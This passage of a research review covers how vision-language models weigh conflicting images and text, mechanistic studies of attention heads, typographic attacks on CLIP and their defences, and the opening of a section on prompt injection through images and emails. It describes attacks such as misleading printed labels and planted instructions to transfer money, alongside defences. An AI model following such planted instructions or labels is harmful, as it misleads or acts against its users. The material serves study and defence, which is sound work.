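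Some models favor the image over the text. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired photographs with false captions and asked models to report either what the image showed or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when reporting the caption than when reporting the image, often naming the object in the image instead.

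### Fine-tuning against misleading passages

Deng and colleagues also tried a training remedy. They fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples, divided evenly between text-only tasks, ordinary image questions, and image questions with correct, misleading or irrelevant passages. On new questions about photographs, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | No passage | Correct passage | Misleading passage |
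|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 → 77.5 | 92.3 → 87.6 | 28.7 → 71.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 → 84.2 | 92.8 → 87.0 | 50.8 → 82.7 |

This is a large improvement for so little data. Prompting the models to focus on the image raised accuracy with misleading passages only to 34.3% and 54.8%. The main drawback was that both models lost about five points when the passage was correct. Deng and colleagues warn that without the text-only examples, a model may learn to reject text indiscriminately.

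The benefit carried over unevenly to other tasks. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy, averaged over the three kinds of passage, rose from 46.4% to 72.3% on web pages but only from 41.0% to 41.6% on mathematical figures.

In the training data, the image was always right when it disagreed with the passage, so a model could do well by trusting every passage less. The same was true in the tests, so they can't show whether the models learned to judge which source was more reliable.

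Deng and colleagues suggest that text preference comes from training on far more text than image data. Their supporting theorem gives an upper bound on a model's error on image-and-text data, and this bound gets looser as the share of text-only data grows. We can't tell from the bound which source a model will follow when the two conflict.

### Is the text stronger, or does it count for more?

A model may often follow the text because the text gives stronger evidence, or because the model is biased in how it combines text and image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tried to separate these explanations by varying how hard the image and the text were to interpret. An image might show one clear red square or a small, half-hidden one. A passage might say that the square is blue, or that it has the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings.

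They measured a model's uncertainty from each source alone by the entropy $H$ of its answer, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability. The relative uncertainty of the text is then

$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_{\text{text}} - H_{\text{image}})}{H_{\text{text}} + H_{\text{image}}}.$$

In all six models tested, the chance of following the text fell steadily as $\Delta H$ rose. A model's balance point is the value of $\Delta H$ at which it follows each source half the time. For the Qwen models it was negative, so they followed the text at least half the time only when the text was clearly easier than the image. For the LLaVA models it was close to zero or positive.

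These curves don't show whether a model reaches its answer by switching to whichever source it is more confident about or by blending the two. Barua and colleagues designed their October 2026 experiment to distinguish these possibilities.

They used 2,765 conflicts: 1,000 about documents and 1,000 about photographs, with passages from Deng and colleagues, and 765 about real-world scenes such as traffic lights. They blurred each image to six levels and replaced the words in each passage in six steps, from none to all. They then tested four open VLMs on all 36 combinations for each conflict.

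Blurring the image moved the models towards the text's answer, and garbling the passage moved them towards the image's. So the models did take some account of how reliable each source was. On documents, even slight blur was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B from the image to the text, probably because it wiped out small print. (The researchers had also shrunk the documents to about a fifteenth of their original number of pixels.)

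### Deriving the combination rule

Let $a_T$ be the answer that the text $t$ supports, and $a_V$ the answer that the image $v$ supports. Barua and colleagues measure the model's preference between them as log-odds. If the model has both sources and the question $q$, and gives the two answers the probabilities $p_T$ and $p_V$, its preference is

$$s_J = \log \frac{p_T}{p_V}.$$

A positive $s_J$ means the model favours the text's answer, and a negative one means it favours the image's. Each answer's score is its average log-probability per token, which avoids penalising longer answers but makes $s_J$ only approximately a log-odds.

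By Bayes' rule, $s_J$ is the sum of the evidence from the two sources together and the prior, $\pi_0$, which is the model's preference when it has only the question:

$$s_J = \log \frac{P(t, v \mid a_T, q)}{P(t, v \mid a_V, q)} + \pi_0.$$

Now suppose the model treats the text and the image as independent once the answer is fixed. The joint probabilities become products, and the log of a product is a sum, so the evidence splits into a part from the text, $e_T$, and a part from the image, $e_V$:

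$$s_J = e_T + e_V + \pi_0.$$

We can't observe $e_T$ directly, but we can ask the model the question with only the passage. Its preference in that case, $s_T$, is the text evidence plus the prior, so $e_T = s_T - \pi_0$. Similarly, asking with only the image gives $e_V = s_V - \pi_0$. We subtract the prior because adding $s_T$ and $s_V$ would count it twice.

An ideal observer would use this sum as it stands. To allow for bias, Barua and colleagues give each source a weight, which stays the same across all the examples in a dataset:

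$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

The ratio $\beta_T/\beta_V$ measures integration bias, and a value above 1 means that the model gives extra weight to text.

Suppose the text evidence is +4, the image evidence is −2 and the prior is zero. From the passage alone, the model would give the text's answer with a probability of 98%, and from the image alone it would give the image's answer with a probability of 88%. Let the weights be 0.8 for text and 1.2 for the image. Then

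$$s_J = 0.8 \times 4 + 1.2 \times (-2) + 0 = 3.2 - 2.4 = +0.8.$$

The model chooses the text's answer with a probability of 69%, even though it weights the image one and a half times as heavily as the text. If someone garbled the passage until its evidence fell to 2.5, the total would be −0.4 and the model would follow the image. Counting only the final answers would suggest a text preference in the first case and an image preference in the second, though the model's bias hadn't changed.

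### How well the rule fits

Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights using only conflicts in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted preferences on new examples in which both were. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that each rule explains, averaged over the three datasets:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
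| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence without weights | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence with two weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two weights and an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Free weights for everything, plus a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The models seem to blend the two sources, since the switching rule does much worse. The interaction term, which lets the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image evidence, adds almost nothing. The most flexible rule helps slightly for Qwen3.5-4B, because that model gives its prior only about half to two thirds of the weight Bayes' rule requires.

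Barua and colleagues also tested the weights on other kinds of damage, blacking out parts of the images and rewriting the passages to be vaguer but still fluent. The old weights predicted the new preferences almost as well as newly fitted ones, with $R^2$ at most 0.021 lower.

Scoring two fixed answers can give a different result from letting a model reason before it answers. When the models reasoned first, their choices agreed with the sign of $s_J$ in 75% to 82% of cases, counting only choices that didn't depend on the order of the options.

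### What the weights show about text preference

For the conflicts about photographs, the fitted weights and average evidence from undamaged inputs were:

| Model | Text weight | Image weight | Text evidence | Image evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.86 | 0.59 | 4.8 | −3.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.43 | 0.76 | 6.1 | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 12.0 | −8.5 | +3.4 |
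| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.48 | 0.77 | 8.3 | −2.9 | +1.5 |

The last column applies the rule to these averages and includes the small average prior. All four totals favour the text, but only Qwen2.5-VL-3B clearly weights text more heavily than the image. Gemma3-4B has the largest total, though its weights are almost equal. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weight the image more heavily, but their totals still favour the text because its evidence is two to three times as strong.

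Text evidence was stronger on average for every model and dataset, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. This is partly because of how the conflicts were built. For example, a passage gives the invoice number outright as 52479, whereas the model has to find and read the number in the image. On undamaged inputs, models preferred the intended answer in 92% to 96% of cases when given only the passage and in 69% to 91% when given only the image.

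The extra weight some models give text isn't very robust. On real-world scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratio was 1.44 when Barua and colleagues fitted individual examples, but 1.09 when they fitted averages. The 7B version had ratios close to 1 on all three datasets. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted the image more with both fitting methods.

However, integration bias is a narrow measure of over-reliance, because it only compares each source's effect in combination with its effect alone. If a model reads images badly even without a passage, this counts as weak image evidence, not as bias. Linear probes have the opposite limitation, since they don't detect when a model uses good features poorly.

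### Reliance that reverses between tasks

*Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) tested whether models have a fixed preference for text. If they did, degrading the text should always affect them more than degrading the image. The tests used two kinds of conflict. In the arithmetic tasks, a model received one word problem as an image of text and a different problem as ordinary text. In the chart task, it received a chart and a written report that gave different answers to the same question. The researchers degraded one source at a time, from clean to barely legible, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the source that stayed clean.

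On the arithmetic tasks, five of the six open VLMs reacted more strongly to damaged text. On the charts, all six reacted more strongly to damaged images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the exception on arithmetic. It reacted about equally to both kinds of damage on GSM8K, the larger of the two sets of word problems, and more strongly to damaged images on the smaller set, SVAMP. The table gives median shifts in log-probability per token for three of the six models, with arithmetic figures from GSM8K:

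| Model | Arithmetic, text damaged | Arithmetic, image damaged | Charts, text damaged | Charts, image damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | 4.84 | 0.75 | 4.48 | 7.38 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.51 | 2.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.78 | 3.24 |

Two commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, also reacted more to damaged charts than to damaged reports. On arithmetic, GPT-5.6-Luna reacted more to damaged text, as most of the open models did.

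These figures measure how much a model's preference shifts, not which source it prefers at the start. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's preference barely shifted when the image of an arithmetic problem became illegible. That could mean it was hardly using the image to begin with, and several of the models initially favoured the text on these problems. The reversal is therefore compatible with a strong text preference in arithmetic, but it rules out the idea that text always matters more.

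The larger effect can move from text to image between tasks even if the weights stay the same, so this result isn't evidence that the models change their weights. Take the weights from the worked example, 0.8 for text and 1.2 for the image. Suppose that in arithmetic, damage removes 3 units of text evidence or 0.5 units of image evidence. Damaging the text then shifts the preference by 2.4, and damaging the image shifts it by 0.6. If damage to either source removes 2 units in the chart task, the shifts are 1.6 for text and 2.4 for the image.

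Ghosh and colleagues tried to rule out unequal damage by adjusting for how much each kind of degradation lowered accuracy when the model had only that source, and the reversal remained. But accuracy is a rough measure of evidence, because a model can lose most of its confidence and still answer correctly. They didn't measure $e_T$ and $e_V$ at each level of damage, which would settle the question.

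The reversal persisted when images of plain tables replaced the charts, so it doesn't depend on bars and axes. The two tasks still differ in other ways, including how directly the answer appears in each source.

### Attention heads that favour one source

The combination rule describes how a model behaves, but not what inside the model causes that behaviour. Other researchers have looked for the cause in attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer that move information between tokens.

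Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL, at the last token of the prompt. They found heads that push towards the image's content, heads that push towards the caption's, and "router heads" that push towards whichever source the question asks about. They then made one head of each kind ten times stronger. Accuracy in reporting the requested source changed as follows on two sets of photographs:

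| Head made stronger | CIFAR-10, report image | CIFAR-10, report caption | Pascal VOC, report image | Pascal VOC, report caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 98.3% | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| Image head | 47.5% | 90.5% | 96.3% | 55.0% |
| Caption head | 24.8% | 99.3% | 73.5% | 96.3% |
| Router head | 44.5% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 92.3% |

Strengthening the image head therefore helped on questions about images but made the model much worse at reporting captions. The router head had a better trade-off, though it lowered caption accuracy by 4.9 points on a set of bird photographs. Neither head came close to solving the problem on CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny.

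*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) found heads with a much larger effect. The researchers overstated the number of objects in an image, for instance by asking a model to describe four waterlilies when there were three, so the false claim was in the request itself rather than in a separate passage. The three models they tested usually gave the true number when the image had two to four objects, but repeated the false number in up to 80% to 90% of cases when it had more. The models were also less confident of the true count in images with more than four objects, even when they had counted correctly without the false prompt.

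The researchers then replaced the output of selected heads with its average value, which removes whatever the head was carrying about the particular prompt. They did this to three heads in Qwen2-VL-7B and ten in each of the other two models:

| Model | Repeated the false number | Gave the true number | Ordinary counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% → 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% | 76.9% → 81.2% |
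| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% → 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% | 78.5% → 79.3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% → 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% | 80.3% → 79.4% |

Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers had little effect. Removing the chosen heads had small side effects. Scores on a broad test of visual skills changed by less than two points. Two models were as good as before at repeating a sentence, and Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 96%.

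The same heads also mattered for colour. When a prompt gave an object the wrong colour, removing these heads cut the rate at which LLaVA-OneVision-7B accepted the wrong colour from 99% to 5%. Some of that drop came from the 16% of new answers that mentioned no colour.

Many of the heads are in the earliest layers. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B share five of their ten most influential heads. The two models have different image encoders but the same underlying language model, so the copying probably comes from the language model rather than from how images were added to it.

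Removing such heads permanently can be a blunt remedy. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, switched them off only when a small classifier detected a conflict. Their questions presupposed something false about the image. In five VLMs, they found heads that drive the model towards the false premise and heads that resist it. The first group is spread more widely, and its total effect is about 1.5 times that of the second.

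With the classifier, the rate at which LLaVA-NeXT-7B accepted false premises fell from 44% to 26%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points. InternVL3-8B's rate fell from 69% to 47%, but its accuracy dropped by nearly five points. Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepted fewer false premises to begin with, improved only from 31% to 26%.

In the counting and false-premise experiments, the image is always right. They show that particular heads carry misleading text into the answer, but not what would happen if the same heads carried text that corrected a misleading image. Jiang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

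### Which failures training should target

Under the combination rule, a model might wrongly follow text because the image evidence is too weak, the weights are wrong, or the prior is too strong. Each cause requires different training.

In measurements by Barua and colleagues, weak image evidence was the most common reason models followed the text over the image. If the image is illegible, the model is right to rely on the text. If the image is clear and the model reads it badly, training should improve its reading of images. Counting is a good candidate for this training, because models are less sure of the count, and more easily misled, when there are more than four objects.

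Changing the weights is a less promising general remedy. GLM-4.6V-Flash already weights images more heavily than text. Setting both weights to their average would raise its total on photographs from +1.5 to about +3.1, so it would follow the text even more. Bringing the total to zero without improving the image evidence would require weighting the image about 2.7 times as heavily as the text, and such a model would often follow a poor image over an accurate passage. Methods that aim for equal use of the inputs could therefore make this problem worse, and correcting the weights makes sense only for a model with a measured bias towards text, such as Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

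The prior matters most when the image shows something unusual. In the experiments by Barua and colleagues, the average prior was close to zero, so it can't explain their models' overall preference for text. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Ten of eleven open VLMs were more likely to give the image's answer when the image was clearer and when the prior was weaker. Blur and noise also made GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rely less on the image.

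Clarity and prior strength explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in which answer won, far less than the combination rule explains. This is probably partly because Vankadaru and DuTell estimated the strength of the visual evidence from the amount of blur or noise, whereas Barua and colleagues measured how much each image actually influenced the model.

Vankadaru and DuTell sharpened the unexpected object and raised its contrast, but models were no more likely to give the answer that matched the image. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They showed ten VLMs images such as a blue banana and found that a linear probe could recover the colour from early layers about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". The models had therefore encoded the colour even when they answered "yellow". Training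 the image encoder further would probably do little for such cases, so training should target how the language model uses the encoder's output.

Adjusting a model after training has had limited success in resolving these conflicts. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues shifted a model's internal activations towards the answer supported by the image and gained at most 3.8 points. Vankadaru and DuTell amplified the attention heads that carry evidence from the image and recovered between 12% and 33% of the cases where the model had followed its prior instead.

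Whichever failure a remedy targets, the training data need conflicts where the text is right as well as ones where the image is right. *CARGO-VL* (2026) uses four conditions: both sources are right, only the image is right, only the text is right, or both are wrong. A model can't do well on all four by always trusting the same source, whereas that strategy could still work in the fine-tuning by Deng and colleagues. Measuring the evidence, weights and prior again after training would show which of them had changed.

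## When words inside an image override what it shows

A misleading label stuck to an object reaches a VLM as part of the image, unlike a misleading caption, which arrives as text and competes with the image. Researchers at OpenAI described the effect of such labels in March 2021 while studying CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported at the time that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when someone put a handwritten note reading "iPod" on the fruit. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* called such cases typographic attacks and noted that they require only pen and paper.

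*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. The team attributed this to some units in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One unit, for example, responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a photo of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

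### Why captions teach an encoder to read

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector. Training takes a batch of images with their captions and teaches the model to match each image with its own caption. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

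where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the model separates close matches. Training of this kind is called contrastive. To classify a new image, CLIP compares it with a short phrase for each possible label and picks the closest.

Suppose a batch contains four photographs of paperbacks, each with its title in the caption. An encoder that recognises only "a paperback" can at best give the right caption a probability of a quarter on average, for a loss of about 1.4. An encoder that reads the title might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. The loss doesn't distinguish reading the title from recognising the object.

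Web captions often repeat words that appear in the image, which gives a model many chances to match the two by reading. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text detector over LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned web images, and found text in 55% of them. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% when they allowed for spelling errors by the detector. They then erased the text from the images and measured CLIP's similarity score between each image and its caption. The average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297, whereas erasing random areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326.

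Data selection probably made this worse. The LAION team used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-text pairs with low similarity, so later models were trained on data filtered with a model that already favoured matching words. OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION-2B, matches pictures of words with the same words in text form even more strongly than the original CLIP.

Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models on different selections of three million image-caption pairs. Models trained on a random selection reached 20.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs of objects and animals, and those trained on images without text reached 22.8%. Accuracy was 19.3% when the images contained text but shared no words with their captions, and 3.1% when at least 30% of the caption words appeared in the image. Text in the images therefore did little harm to object recognition unless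 the captions repeated it.

This resembles the shared error signal in joint training, with the visible word in the role of the dominant modality.

But removing such images can make a model worse at reading. In BLIP, pretraining on images without text gave 71.2% on general questions about photographs and 13.7% on questions that require reading. Pretraining only on images with text gave 68.9% and 19.1%.

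### Competition within one modality

In a typographic attack, features of the printed word compete with features of the object within one modality, and the word can override the object even when the encoder detects both. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on each layer of five OpenCLIP models, using photographs of objects with the name of a different object printed on them. At the last layer, a probe could identify the printed word more than 99% of the time in every model. Information about the object built up gradually over the layers, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half.

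Methods that balance whole modalities don't separate the words in an image from the objects it shows. Gradient blending gives the image one loss and one weight. If visible words help predict the answer on new examples, the image loss generalises well and gets a larger weight, which trains the encoder to recognise words as well as objects. Modality dropout either removes the whole image, including both words and objects, or removes the accompanying text and leaves the image unchanged.

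Making a model rely more on its images could strengthen the attack. Suppose a photo of an apple labelled "pear" gives image evidence of +1 for "pear" over "apple", and there is no other evidence. Under the combination rule from Barua and colleagues, a model with an image weight of 1 answers "pear" with a probability of 73%. Doubling the weight raises that to 88%. The same change would help if the image evidence favoured "apple", so the effect depends on whether the word or the fruit produces the stronger feature in the encoder.

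These are inferences from how the methods work, since no published study appears to have tested gradient blending or modality dropout against typographic attacks. Dropout might help if it erased only the words from a random share of training images and kept the object's name as the target. That would require a way to find the words first, which neither method provides.

### Switching off the heads that carry words

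Hufe and colleagues looked for the part of CLIP that moves the written word into its final output. In these models, the encoder adds an extra vector, called the class token, to the image patches. The class token collects information from the patches through attention, and CLIP compares its final value with the labels. If a few attention heads copy written words into the class token, switching them off should reduce the attack's effect.

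To find them, the researchers printed words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head $h$, they measured how much of the class token's attention to the patches went to the printed area:

$$T_h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)}.$$

Here $D$ is the set of photographs and $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention to patch $t$ in photograph $x$. (The paper sums over photographs, which gives the same ranking.) In the smallest model, most heads did not attend especially to the printed area, but a few in the second half of the network scored more than two standard deviations above the mean.

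A head with high attention may have no effect on the answer, so the algorithm switches off each head's contribution to the class token in ranked order and checks the result. It keeps the change if accuracy on attacked images improves, and it stops when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. It selected 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of the 288 in the next size up.

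To test causation more directly, the researchers also fixed the class token's attention to itself at $\alpha$ in the selected heads and scaled its attention to the patches to add up to $1-\alpha$. They left the images and the other heads unchanged. The printed word influenced the classification less as $\alpha$ rose and more as it fell.

On ImageNet-100-typo, a 100-class version of ImageNet with misleading words added, the defence helped ViT-G most, raising its accuracy by 22.06 points, from 46.7% to 68.8%. This recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to the misleading words, while accuracy on the ordinary images fell from 83.2% to 82.6%. Gains on real photographs of objects with sticky notes varied more, from 9 to 31 points across the five models. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than one point in two cases, both in the same model, which lost 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food.

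The method also worked on a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one set of images, misleading words cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the selected heads raised it to 81.4%. Classifying lesions doesn't require reading, so losing that ability does little harm.

In other uses it lowers accuracy a lot. On a test of recognising single printed words, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. The second-smallest model's accuracy fell from 66% to 36% when it had few words to choose from.

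A simpler defence did better on the main test. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find the words and blurred them heavily. ViT-G then scored 79.6% on the attacked images, almost eleven points more than with its heads switched off, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Blurring requires running the detector on every image, whereas switching off the heads is a one-time change, but for someone who only wants protection and can run the detector, blurring looks like the better choice on this evidence.

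### Finding the heads without labels

The search in Dyslexify needs images with known labels, because it checks accuracy after each head. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, avoid this by asking what each head represents. They train a small network to break each head's output into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature, they collect the $N$ images that activate it most and calculate how similar those images are to each other on average:

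$$\text{CS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(z_i, z_j),$$

where $z_i$ is CLIP's vector for image $i$. They call this the clarity score. A feature for mallards collects pictures of mallards and scores high. A feature for printed text collects book covers, watermarks and product labels, which have little else in common, so it scores low. Heads whose features score unusually low for their layer are the ones to suppress.

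The largest improvement was for ViT-H/14, whose accuracy on a small set of photographs with sticky notes rose 46.9 points, from 39.4% to 86.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by half a point. The largest model, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points on ordinary images, well above the drop of "up to 1%" reported in the abstract. A gated version reduces that loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large for the current image. However, the gate needs some labelled images for tuning and protects somewhat less.

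*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, replaces the trained features with random directions in each head's output. It adds words to unlabelled images, records their positions, and uses gradients to find which heads draw on those areas. The method takes under a minute per model on one graphics processor.

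Other defences rely on training. Defense-Prefix, which Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui introduced in 2023, leaves CLIP's weights alone and learns an extra token to put before each label. PAINT, by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP itself and then averages the new weights with the old ones to preserve its general abilities. The comparisons in these papers include Defense-Prefix but not PAINT's fine-tuning. Averaged over five sizes of CLIP, the accuracies were:

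| Defence | Ordinary images | RTA-100 (mixed attacks) | Disentangling (sticky notes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% |
| Clarity score, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% |
| Random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% |

Small differences in the last column mean little because, judging by the percentages, the tests don't seem to have all used the same number of photographs. The Dyslexify row comes from a rerun by Liu and colleagues. Dyslexify's original results were somewhat better, at 68.5% and 70.7%. Even so, switching off well-chosen heads did at least as well as the trained prefix on average. On ordinary images, the prefix raised accuracy slightly in two of the five models, and Dyslexify and the gated clarity score each did so in one.

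As a check, Liu and colleagues suppressed twenty equally sized random sets of heads in each model. The average effect on attacked images ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8, and ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points. Suppressing the heads chosen by the clarity score raised accuracy on attacked images by 13 to 23 points, although in ViT-bigG/14 the best random set came within 0.2 points of that gain.

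The score can also mislead because it relies on CLIP to judge which images are similar, and CLIP treats images as similar when they contain the same word. When the researchers printed the same few words on all the images used for scoring, features for text looked clear, and the ranking became almost useless. Measuring similarity with an encoder trained without captions fixed this.

### Small gains in full vision-language models

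Many VLMs use CLIP or a similar encoder and can inherit its weakness. *SCAM* (2025) tested models on real photographs containing misleading words and found that models in the LLaVA family inherit this weakness, though larger language models reduce it. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) similarly found that the more powerful VLMs of the time were less easily distracted but still vulnerable.

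The defences for CLIP carry over to VLMs much less well. CLIP's classification depends only on the class token, but a VLM usually passes all the patch tokens to its language model. Hufe and colleagues note that their method protects only the class token, so words in the image can still influence the language model through the patch tokens.

Liu and colleagues adapted their method by setting the selected heads' output to zero for every token. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about images with misleading words. The easiest of three sets gave these accuracies:

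| Model | No added words | Attacked | Attacked, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.6% | 49.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.9% | 74.1% | 75.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 63.6% | 63.7% |

In Gemma, the words lowered the score by almost 45 points, and the defence recovered about two of those points. Randomly selected heads from the same layers recovered as much on the easy and medium sets, so the choice of heads mattered only on the hardest set. The paper on random directions reports similarly small average gains of at most 1.7 points, though its abstract describes them as substantial.

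One likely reason is that reading in a VLM doesn't depend on a few heads in the image encoder. Developers train these models on large amounts of text in images, and the language model can assemble a word from many patch tokens. In CLIP, a small set of heads can carry written words into a single summary vector, but that result may not extend to a system that uses all the patches.

### Changing the words and checking the answer

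Another approach leaves the model alone and edits the image. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, first compared ways of altering the misleading words in 600 images. Two VLMs averaged 57.1% on the attacked images and 88.9% on the originals. Changing how the words looked, for instance with a different font or a mild blur, raised accuracy to only 64.6%. Changing or destroying what they said raised it to 86.6%. (The heavy blur in the CLIP experiment belongs with the second group, because it made the words illegible.)

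Their defence, QuISE, works on any VLM that can answer questions, including commercial ones whose internals are secret:

1. A text detector and the VLM locate the words in the image, and the VLM picks out those that might affect its answer.
2. The system makes two edited copies of the image. In each, it replaces those words with different ones that have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
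3. The VLM answers the question for both copies. If the two answers agree, the system uses that answer, and otherwise it keeps the answer for the original image.

Suppose an image shows an apple labelled "pear", and the label is changed to "theory" in one copy and "method" in another. If the question is what the object is, the VLM should answer "apple" for both copies, and the system uses that answer. If the question is what the label says, the answers for the two copies differ, so the system goes back to the original image and answers "pear".

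Lu and colleagues tested this on four VLMs with 8,558 attacked images. The method corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by the misleading words and introduced errors in about 1% or less of the answers that had been right despite the attack. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 78.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 72.7% to 85.8%. Asking the model to look for suspicious text before answering corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors. On the same images, Defense-Prefix corrected 39% and Dyslexify 58%, but those figures come from CLIP models, so they aren't directly comparable.

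The agreement check matters most for questions that require reading. On two sets of such questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 40% of its normal score with a single edited copy and no check. It kept 80% with two copies and 83% with three copies that all had to agree. The remaining loss probably comes from cases where the copies led to the same wrong guess. A loss this large would still rule out the method for a system that mainly processes invoices or forms. The method also needs several extra calls to the model for each image that contains relevant text.

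### Reading only when the question calls for it

How sensitive a model should be to text in an image depends on the task. A model that sorts fruit should ignore labels, one that checks labels should read them, and a general assistant has to do both. The heads that CLIP uses for words can't make this distinction. Liu and colleagues found that, in the smallest model they tested, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words, so the heads seem to detect the look of writing rather than its relevance. Their gate is unlikely to help with documents either, because it responds to unusually strong activity in those heads, which a page of text would also cause. They did not measure how much the gate impairs reading.

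*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) takes a more flexible approach by giving the image encoder an instruction along with the image. The researchers tested it by printing the name of one ImageNet category on a picture of another. The encoder represented either the picture or the word, depending on the instruction, and telling it to ignore the text made it more robust to typographic attacks. The encoder can still read, but the instruction has to specify correctly whether the words matter. That is easy for "What fruit is this?" but harder for "What is in this jar?", because the label may be the best evidence and the model still has to judge whether to believe it.

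## Does rebalancing make models less open to prompt injection?

A model can believe or doubt the claim on a jar's label, but a planted instruction can do harm even if the model draws no false conclusion from it. For example, a good model asked to summarise an email containing an order to transfer 500 dollars would read the order correctly and might mention it in the summary, but would not transfer anything.

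Prompt injection exploits a model's readiness to follow instructions in its input. Gradient blending, modality dropout and similar methods change how much a network learns from each input when it predicts answers, so they affect an input's weight as evidence, meaning how much it changes what the model takes to be true. These two properties are separate. A model should give an email full weight as evidence of what the sender wrote, without following any instructions in it.

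No published study appears to have tested gradient blending or modality dropout against prompt injection. The most closely related experiments suggest that some kinds of rebalancing would make injection through images easier, and that the training that reduces injection works differently from rebalancing.

### Authority inside the model

Some evidence suggests that models represent authority separately. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of images, video and audio in which a planted instruction competes with the user's question. They completed each example with an answer to either the user or the planted instruction, then trained linear probes on the model's activations to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The probes were almost 100% accurate in most layers, but the answers may also differ in style, which would make them easier to tell apart.

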